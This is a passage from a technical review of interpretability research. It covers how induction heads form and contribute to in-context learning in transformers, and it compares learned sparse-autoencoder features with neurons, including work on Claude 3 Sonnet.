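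In a mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer model, training pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols from the start. At first, it pushes the first layer mostly towards the current position, which does not help induction. The first layer begins to favour the previous symbol only once the second layer has started to match. In full transformers, the evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear.

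The analysis also predicted that the first layer would temporarily favour looking back by any odd number of positions, even though only looking back by one is useful. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the loss dropped. Because the pattern does not help with the task, its appearance is good evidence that the simplified model captures something about how the transformers learn.

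*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that these experiments assumed unlimited data. A model that saw the same few chains repeatedly could memorise them instead of learning to estimate their probabilities, so it might go through different stages.

### Three numbers that account for an induction head

After reading the weights of the standard two-layer model, Muşat and colleagues proved how induction heads develop in a simpler version. This version simplifies the attention layers and stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the residual stream. If vectors for items and labels have D entries, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D is 64. They proved that training changes these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the value of D.

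The proof uses the symmetry of the data. The vectors for items have no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The average update to the weights must therefore treat all directions alike. For the block of weights that compares items with one another, the update must be a multiple of the identity matrix, which a single number describes. The same argument reduces the other blocks to one or two numbers each, or to zero. This leaves 3 numbers in the first attention layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output matrix. If all the weights start at zero, every update preserves this structure.

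By the end of training, only three of the 19 numbers were large, one for each step of an induction head (looking back by one position, matching and copying). When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner, so the other 16 did not help it form.

For the model with three numbers, a proof shows that the numbers always grow in the same order and that the time until the induction head forms increases with the square of the context length. If each sequence has twice as many tokens, the induction head takes about four times as long to form.

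The theorem about 19 dimensions assumes that all weights start at zero and that each update uses the average over all possible data. When Muşat and colleagues trained the simplified model on random samples instead, the final weights still had the predicted structure. The symmetry is harder to find in language, where words differ in frequency and meaning. The task requires only induction, so the result also cannot show whether other mechanisms form at the same time in a language model.

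### Predicting the moment in language models

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They also studied six Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over training and took the point where it began to rise sharply as the time when induction heads emerged.

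Two settings were enough to predict this moment well: the batch size B, which is the number of sequences in each update, and the context length C, the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

U = T / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

where T is a constant of about 570,000. Each update uses BC tokens, so the number of training tokens is

N = UBC = T B^0.63 C^0.38

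| Batch size | Context length | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986 across 35 models. Adding model size to the formula did not improve its predictions. The Pythia models are a useful test of this because they all used the settings in the last row and differ mainly in size. Olsson and colleagues had also seen the phase change at similar points in models of very different sizes. Those models also had similar training settings, which would explain the narrow window.

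The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models, which used about a million tokens per update. For context lengths between 512 and 8,192 tokens, it predicts that induction heads emerge after 0.4 to 0.75 billion tokens, earlier than the reported 1 to 3 billion. The long warm-up used for these models may partly explain the difference. Aoyama and colleagues used a warm-up of only 1 per cent of training for their own models, and their formula does not include the learning rate.

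In these measurements, whether induction heads seemed to form before the models improved depended on how improvement was measured. Prefix matching always rose slightly before the models became accurate at completing repeated pairs of tokens, which could suggest that the heads formed first and caused the improvement. But accuracy counts only the model's top prediction, and the average rank of the correct token began to improve at about the same time as prefix matching.

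Models that formed induction heads earlier were not always better. With the context length fixed at 1,024, increasing the batch size up to 64 lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, larger batches still made induction heads emerge in fewer updates, but they raised the final loss. All the models were trained on a billion tokens, so those with larger batches had fewer updates in which to learn everything else.

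### Which data produces induction heads

Induction is useful only if the text repeats itself. Aoyama and colleagues measured the frequency and reliability of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A, B, C, D, E, F, A, B, E, F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

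In one experiment, 60 small models were trained on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of real text, with a different combination of frequency and reliability for each model. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed whenever the reliability was 0.3 or higher. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. That last combination gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, which did produce induction heads. Frequent repetition apparently does not make up for copying that rarely gives the right next word.

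Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. In an experiment with artificial languages, the prefix-matching measure detected no induction heads when the current token had no influence on the next one, even when the frequency and reliability of repetition were both 0.9, though some other measures showed partial induction. When repetition was barely frequent and reliable enough, induction heads formed only in the language that had groups of similar words and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do.

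### Context length in toy tasks and pretraining

Toy models and language models both change suddenly when induction heads form, but ordinary one-layer models of either kind do not. The toy experiments suggest that the change is sudden because several parts have to develop together, which is a plausible explanation for language models too. But Singh and colleagues clamped activations only in their small models, so their experiments don't rule out additional causes in pretraining.

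The results from the two settings seem to conflict on context length. Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts delay induction heads, while Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed. Part of the conflict comes from the unit used to measure training. According to the formula for language models, when the context length doubles, induction heads form after about 35 per cent fewer updates but 30 per cent more tokens.

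The tasks also differ. In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer sequence has more items to search, but still only one prediction counts towards the loss. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer context gives it more to learn from in each update. Longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, over 95 per cent of sequences contained no repeated pair, and no induction heads formed.

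Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts make the search harder in language models, but that the benefits usually outweigh the added difficulty. Their repeated runs with a batch size of 16 are consistent with that explanation. Lengthening the context from 64 to 256 tokens reduced the number of updates by about two thirds, and going from 256 to 1,024 roughly halved it. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 reduced it by about 11 per cent, much less than the 35 per cent the formula predicts.

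## What induction heads contribute: ablation in small and large models

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They had in mind a looser kind of copying than the exact rule, in which a head finds something earlier in the text that is similar to the current token, rather than identical to it, and predicts something similar to what followed. If a sentence appears in English and then in French, such a head could find the English counterpart of the current French word, attend to the next English word, and raise the probability of its French translation.

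The researchers graded their own evidence. They separated the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they contribute most of it, and gave these grades to their strongest argument in each case:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
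| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation. For large models, the researchers relied on the timing of the phase change and on the models' resemblance to small ones. They considered the overall case relatively strong but not conclusive.

### Removing one head at a time

In the small models, Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time by setting each head's contribution to the residual stream to zero. They repeated this at many points in training, for more than 50,000 ablations in all, and measured the effect on the token-loss difference.

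For their main results, the researchers kept the later heads' attention patterns fixed from the intact model, so an ablation changed only what those heads copied. An induction head therefore still attends to its target after the previous-token head it relies on is removed, so these results can't show how much the models depend on their previous-token heads.

In the attention-only models, induction heads seemed to produce almost all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the difference, which would normally indicate better in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either its general knowledge of language or the context, so the context contributes more when that knowledge is damaged. For example, if removing a head raises a model's loss from 4.0 to 4.3 at the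 50th token and from 3.6 to 3.7 at the 500th, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6, although the model predicts worse at both positions.

For small models with MLP layers, the researchers thought the ablations only suggested that induction heads were the main mechanism. They had no ablations for their larger models. The compute needed for a full set of ablations grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 4/3, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. A model ten times as large would need about 21 times as much compute.

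Removing a head also removes anything it does besides induction. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a way to separate the two in a comment published with the paper. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced an induction head's attention with a simple rule: attend to exact matches and to the first token of the text. This preserved about 65 per cent of the benefit lost by removing the head. Allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. Even in these very small models, about a quarter of the head's benefit therefore came from attention that the rules did not describe.

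### Heads that also translate and match patterns

Olsson and colleagues looked for the looser kind of copying in their largest model, which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They described three heads that met their definition of an induction head on repeated random tokens. Two of these heads also did something more abstract on other text.

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
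| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head worked on text that repeated the same sentences in English, French and German. It attended to the earlier-language equivalent of the next word, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. It did not always directly raise the score of the correct translation, and the researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output first.

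The test of the pattern-matching head used short lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with a number identifying the template. Just before the number, the head placed about 65 per cent of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines. Spreading its attention evenly over the earlier numbers, regardless of template, would have given about 25 per cent. On the line "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different template.

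Literal copying may be a special case of what these heads do, just as translating from English into English is copying. Or a head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings and do something more abstract when it reads the output of earlier layers, where a French word and its English equivalent may have similar representations. Olsson and colleagues did not establish which explanation was right. They thought these examples showed only that their larger claim was plausible, because a few chosen heads cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

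### Few-shot tasks in larger models

In the first large study of attention heads in few-shot learning, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) examined OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They estimated how important each head was for 14 tasks, including question answering and common-sense reasoning. Testing every head separately would have taken too much computation, so they used the gradient of the loss to estimate how sensitive the model was to each head's output. They then removed heads, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70 per cent of the heads were gone.

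The heads that mattered least for the tasks also tended to have low prefix-matching scores. Removing the bottom 20 per cent preserved most of the model's total prefix-matching score, which began to fall steeply only after 40 per cent. Bansal and colleagues took this overlap as support for the idea that induction heads do more than copy. However, accuracy did not fall much until about 70 per cent of heads were removed, so the model seems to have lost a good deal of prefix matching before it lost much accuracy. Bansal and colleagues also did not remove the induction heads as a group, which would have tested the heads' contribution more directly.

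Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 per cent with their averages, which meant about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

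In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" otherwise. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" meant a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | 3% random removed |
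|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3-8B | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, InternLM2-20B | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Words, Llama-3-8B | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Words, InternLM2-20B | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1 per cent of induction heads reduced this improvement by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads. The effect was smaller or absent on some other tasks, including hate speech detection.

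Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would require. In the word task, for example, a fruit could not attend to the words that had followed earlier fruits. Blocking this pattern in the top 3 per cent of heads lowered InternLM2-20B's accuracy on the letter task to 61.2 per cent, which was worse than removing the heads altogether. They concluded that the heads depend on the pattern. However, because a head's attention still has to sum to one, a blocked head must attend more to other positions. It may copy misleading information from them, which could explain part of the drop.

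These results are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores help with few-shot tasks. But the same heads may also contribute in ways the score doesn't measure. Blocking attention does not fully exclude this, because the blocked positions included the labels in the examples, which a head might use to work out the task. Crosbie and Shutova point out that their experiments could not show whether induction heads are the only mechanism.

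### Function vectors

By then, Hendel et al. and Todd et al. had independently described another mechanism for few-shot learning. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, certain heads produce a function vector, an output that represents the task of giving opposites. This vector can make the model give the opposite of a new word even when the prompt contains no useful examples. Function-vector heads and induction heads could both help with a few-shot task, but an induction head would do so by finding and copying something in the prompt.

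Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They calculated the induction score by prefix matching on 50 random tokens repeated once, averaged over 1,000 sequences.

The function-vector score measures how much a head's output helps when the examples are useless:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for a task and average the head's output. Call the average ā.
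2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt and record the probability of the correct answer to the final question.
4. Run it again with the head's output replaced by ā, and subtract the first probability from the second.

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 5 to 12 per cent, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over many prompts and tasks.

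They also tested whether the resulting vectors could restore accuracy on the task. For each task, they added up the average outputs of the 2 per cent of heads with the highest function-vector scores and inserted the sum about a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

The top 2 per cent of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the other five had between 5 and 15 per cent. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

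### Separating the two kinds of head

This correlation complicates ablation, because removing enough induction heads also removes function-vector heads. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2 per cent contains about 20. A function-vector head at the 93rd percentile for induction has about 70 heads above it on that score, so removing the top 2 per cent leaves it in place but removing the top 10 per cent does not.

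Yin and Steinhardt first ignored this problem and removed the top 1 to 20 per cent of heads by each score. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. The gap between function-vector and induction heads narrowed as they removed more heads and the two sets overlapped more.

They then repeated the ablations with an exclusion rule. When removing induction heads, they kept any that were also in the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the other induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the other function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. The two effects were similar in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and the gap between them grew with model size.

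This is strong evidence that few-shot accuracy on these tasks depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. However, the comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers and chose induction heads for their attention on random text. They reduced this advantage by testing the ablations on 19 tasks that they had not used to score the heads, though some were variations on tasks they had used.

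The choice of tasks may also explain part of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. A model can label a sequence "Foo" or "Bar" by finding a similar example and copying its label, but it usually can't copy the opposite of a new word, because that word is not in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the earlier study attributed the effects of function-vector heads to induction heads. That is plausible, but their 12 models did not include Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B.

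For the token-loss difference, however, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in larger models. Olsson and colleagues used this measure, so their claim could be partly right about the token-loss difference and wrong about few-shot accuracy. But the result doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the token-loss difference in large models.

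The results for small models are harder to reconcile. In the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads, but Olsson and colleagues found clear effects in small models. The studies used different models, removed different numbers of heads and replaced the heads' outputs differently, so it is unclear why their results differ.

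### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or falling slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads probably can't explain the first improvement, though they may explain much of the later one.

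Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training. Their induction scores declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two interpretations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. In this view, copying is easier to learn and helps the model benefit somewhat from its examples, and some heads later replace it with a mechanism that works better. This would explain why the change goes in only one direction, why function-vector heads appear later and in somewhat deeper layers, and why removing a trained model's pure induction heads has little effect on few-shot accuracy. It does not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training. They propose removing induction heads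 during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

On the second interpretation, these heads still do induction but become polysemantic, like many neurons, and combine it with one or more other mechanisms. A head's induction score could then fall because the head divides its attention among more kinds of target, even if it still copies in some texts.

Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores also does serious harm, which would be surprising if few-shot learning needed the combination. But their exclusion rule spared only the top 2 per cent of induction heads. A head at the 93rd percentile for induction would count as a function-vector head with a low induction score, even if it did a fair amount of induction. This weakens the objection, and some heads could be polysemantic while others specialise.

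There is other evidence that single heads do several jobs. The translation and pattern-matching heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also copied random tokens, and the name movers in GPT-2 small score highly on the tests for induction. These cases show that a head with one known function may have others, but they don't show how common polysemantic heads are.

### Copying tokens and copying words

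An induction head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word may be three tokens in one language and two in another, so the tokens may not match up one to one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found what they call concept induction heads, which seem to copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

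To find these heads, the researchers measured a head's effect on the token after next. Suppose "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt in which "waxwing" was about to be repeated and inserted it at the same position in a prompt that had not contained the word. The next token in the second prompt was "w", and they measured how much the inserted output raised the probability of "ax" coming after it. A head that raised this probability was probably carrying information about the whole word. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

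The two rankings shared few of their top heads. When a model was about to copy a word, the token heads mostly attended to the word's first token and the concept heads to its last, where earlier research suggests that models store information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head by replacing its output with an average over random documents. In Llama-2-7b, removing token heads left the model unable to copy lists of random tokens but largely preserved its performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Removing concept heads harmed those three tasks without affecting exact copying. The model could still copy lists of English words after either ablation, presumably because it could use the other kind of head. The other models showed a similar pattern, though the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

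Removing 32 token heads made Llama-2-7b paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy exactly. Llama-3-8b, asked to repeat a Python loop, wrote shorter code with the same purpose. The outputs show that the models kept the meaning but lost the exact wording. A single accuracy score would miss this because it would count both outputs as failures.

In translation, concept heads help determine which word the model translates, and function-vector heads help determine what it does with that word. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

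The division isn't complete. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had by far the highest function-vector score. The third-ranked token head in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt saw a similar change in Pythia, but Feucht and colleagues found no such clear pattern in Pythia.

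These findings support part of the original proposal about looser copying, since concept heads find and copy something more abstract than a token. Researchers usually identify induction heads by testing them on sequences of random tokens, which contain few meaningful words to copy, so the heads that matter most for looser copying may score low on this test.

### Training on extra repetition

Ablation shows what a finished model depends on. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) asked whether training a model to do more induction would improve its few-shot learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text, and others on the same kind of text with short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise had 20 random tokens followed by the same 20, either in the same order or reversed. A third version mixed the two. At first, half of the natural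 passages came with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

In the two smaller model sizes, the training exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. At a billion parameters, induction scores peaked earlier and higher in the model trained only on natural text. Reversed copying barely developed at any size, even in the models trained on it.

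The exercises made little difference to scores on standard few-shot benchmarks. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, models trained with and without the exercises had similar results at the two smaller sizes, but the natural-text model did clearly better at a billion parameters. The smaller models suggest that stronger signs of induction do not necessarily improve few-shot learning. The largest models are a poor test of this, because the exercises did not strengthen induction at that size. Training on less natural text may also have offset some of the exercises' benefit, since the models trained with them were worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

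Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction head in each layer and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simpler tasks for models trained on natural text and models trained with exercises in the original order.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With exercises: induction heads | With exercises: random heads |
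|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models most. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises created several heads that could do the same work, so the others acted as backups when one was missing, but they did not test this directly. Removing random heads improved the smallest model's results by 17 per cent, which suggests that its figures are noisy.

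The 19.5 per cent drop at a billion parameters seems to conflict with the small effect Yin and Steinhardt found in models above that size. But Sabry and Belz did not exclude heads that also had high function-vector scores. In several of their tasks, the correct answer is also a word already in the prompt, which should make copying more useful.

### What an ablation can miss

If two heads can do the same job, removing either one alone may have no effect. Singh and colleagues found this redundancy among the induction heads in their small models. Removing one head at a time would make induction look unimportant in such a model.

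Adding up the effects of separate ablations can overstate the contribution of heads that work in sequence. Suppose a previous-token head and an induction head together raise the probability of a correct token from 10 to 50 per cent, and neither has any effect alone. Removing either head lowers the probability by 40 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 80, twice the actual increase. If the heads were instead duplicates, removing either one would have no effect because the other would remain, and the sum would be zero. Claiming that induction heads supply most of in-context learning requires a way to divide the total between components, and separate ablations do not provide one.

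Heads can also depend on one another in less obvious ways. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching heads", which help a model work out which rules govern the current sequence. Setting these heads to zero made the model's predictions less accurate and its induction heads worse at attending to the right tokens. Removing random heads did much less damage. An induction head's measured contribution can therefore include work done by other heads, and removing those heads can impair induction even if the induction head is left intact.

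The replacement value can also change the result. An induction head's output varies with the token it copies, so replacing the output with almost any average removes that information. A function-vector head may produce nearly the same output throughout a task. If researchers replaced its output on antonym prompts with its average over other antonym prompts, they would put back the vector they meant to remove. An average over many tasks would remove much more. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over passages of ordinary English, Feucht and colleagues over random documents, and Yin and Steinhardt over their collection of few-shot tasks, so the same head could look more important in one study than in another. Yin and Steinhardt also tried replacing outputs with zeros and with the output of a randomly chosen head, and function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy.

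## Learned features compared with neurons

If a layer represents features as directions spread over many neurons, researchers could study those directions instead of the neurons. Researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they have to learn them from the network's activations. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary.

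### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. At each token, the neurons' activations form a vector x of 512 numbers. The encoder turns x into a longer list of feature activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)ᵢ

The decoder then tries to rebuild x from that list:

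x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length 1. Training adjusts the directions, the matrix W_e and the constants b and c to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, which are never negative, so it penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. If a dictionary has more features than neurons, there are usually many ways to write the same x, and the penalty favours those that need few features. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

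The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of the features it keeps, an effect researchers call shrinkage. If x contains a single feature at strength s, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder gives a feature of strength 2 an activation of 1.8 and leaves out a feature of strength 0.1. Barez and colleagues describe several later designs that reduce or avoid shrinkage. One drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations at each token, setting the rest to zero. Typical values of k are between 32 and 150.

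Researchers label an autoencoder's features from the texts on which they fire, just as they do for neurons, and then check each label's precision and recall. They also remove a feature or turn it up to see whether the model's output changes as they would expect from the label. Because the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, an effect on the model's output is independent evidence that the feature reflects something the model uses and not just a pattern in the text.

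### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on activations from 8 billion tokens and focused on one with 4,096 features. The model they studied had the usual polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic script accounts for 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share is 25 per cent when the feature is barely active and 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature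 in the first model.

No single neuron in the model detects Arabic script the way this feature does. The researchers checked the 20 texts that most activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one text, for one neuron. The feature's direction has sizeable components along 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. Someone studying this model neuron by neuron would probably never have learned that it represents Arabic script separately.

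But the Arabic feature does not cover Arabic on its own. It failed to fire on several examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another Arabic feature fired instead. Bricken and colleagues also chose features that were easy to test, such as those for Arabic, Hebrew and DNA sequences, because a simple program can recognise such text from its characters, which it could not do for text about fantasy games. They argue from other evidence that the typical feature in the dictionary is interpretable too, but they never found a single satisfactory measure of a dictionary's quality.

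### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) moved from a one-layer model to a commercial one, applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

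| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many working ones. Some of the dead features may be rare, since a concept could easily occur less than once in 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

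One feature in the largest dictionary fires on both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Other features respond to the same concept in several languages, or to abstract concepts such as sarcasm. To check the features' labels, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a label fitted each text that activated the feature, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). Turning features up or down also changed the model's behaviour in ways that matched their labels.

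These results show that the method still finds interpretable features in a large model. They provide less evidence about neurons, because the dictionaries describe the residual stream rather than an MLP layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer and therefore takes less compute. They also acknowledge that their features are incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation.

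### What the dictionaries miss

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The unexplained part, up to 35 per cent, may affect the model's behaviour, and nobody can interpret it by looking at the features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for returning to neurons, which describe a layer's activations exactly.

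The features a researcher finds also depend on the size of the dictionary. A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger one. This can be helpful, as when a feature that fires on "bank" in every sense splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a larger dictionary may also produce features that each detect a particular word, whatever it means. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts had their own features only in larger dictionaries. Researchers don't know how to recognise the right size, if there is one.

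In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stops firing on some of the cases it should cover. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents starting with S, (0, 1) represents everything else about the word "short", and the activation at "short" is (1, 1). Two features along these directions, each at strength 1, would rebuild the activation exactly, with a total strength of 2. A single feature along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) would also rebuild it exactly, with a total of only 1.41. Training therefore favours the diagonal feature, and the S feature does not activate on "short", even if the model itself uses the two original directions. Anyone using the S feature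 to find words starting with S would miss "short".

The example also shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without having found the model's own features, because several sparse combinations of overlapping directions can produce the same activations. In practice, retraining an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Frequent, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary greatly. The Arabic feature reappeared even when Bricken and colleagues retrained the language model as well as the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues add that broad clusters of related features may be more consistent than individual features.

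### Comparisons with supervised methods

In 2025 several groups compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, including ones that learn from labelled examples. Kantamneni et al. tested them on probing, and Wu, Arora and others tested them on steering, which means pushing a model's output in a chosen direction. The simpler methods often did better on both tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders that year.

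These comparisons are partly unfair to the autoencoder, because a probe learns from labeled examples of the concept it has to detect, while an autoencoder has to describe everything in the activations without labels. But if the autoencoder's features were the units the model computes with, we might expect a detector built from them to need less data or cope better with unfamiliar text, which should offset some of the disadvantage. The results don't show that neurons are better than learned features, since the methods that did best mostly used other directions in activation space.

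Researchers who still use the method mostly defend it as a tool for exploration, because a dictionary, unlike a probe, may turn up a concept that nobody was looking for. Barez and colleagues agree, and recommend considering probes and other supervised methods when the concept is already known. They advise researchers to describe a dictionary as one valid approximation, not as the model's true features, to report how stable features are between training runs, and to test the features' effects by intervention. The defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the original hope of replacing neurons with something more fundamental.

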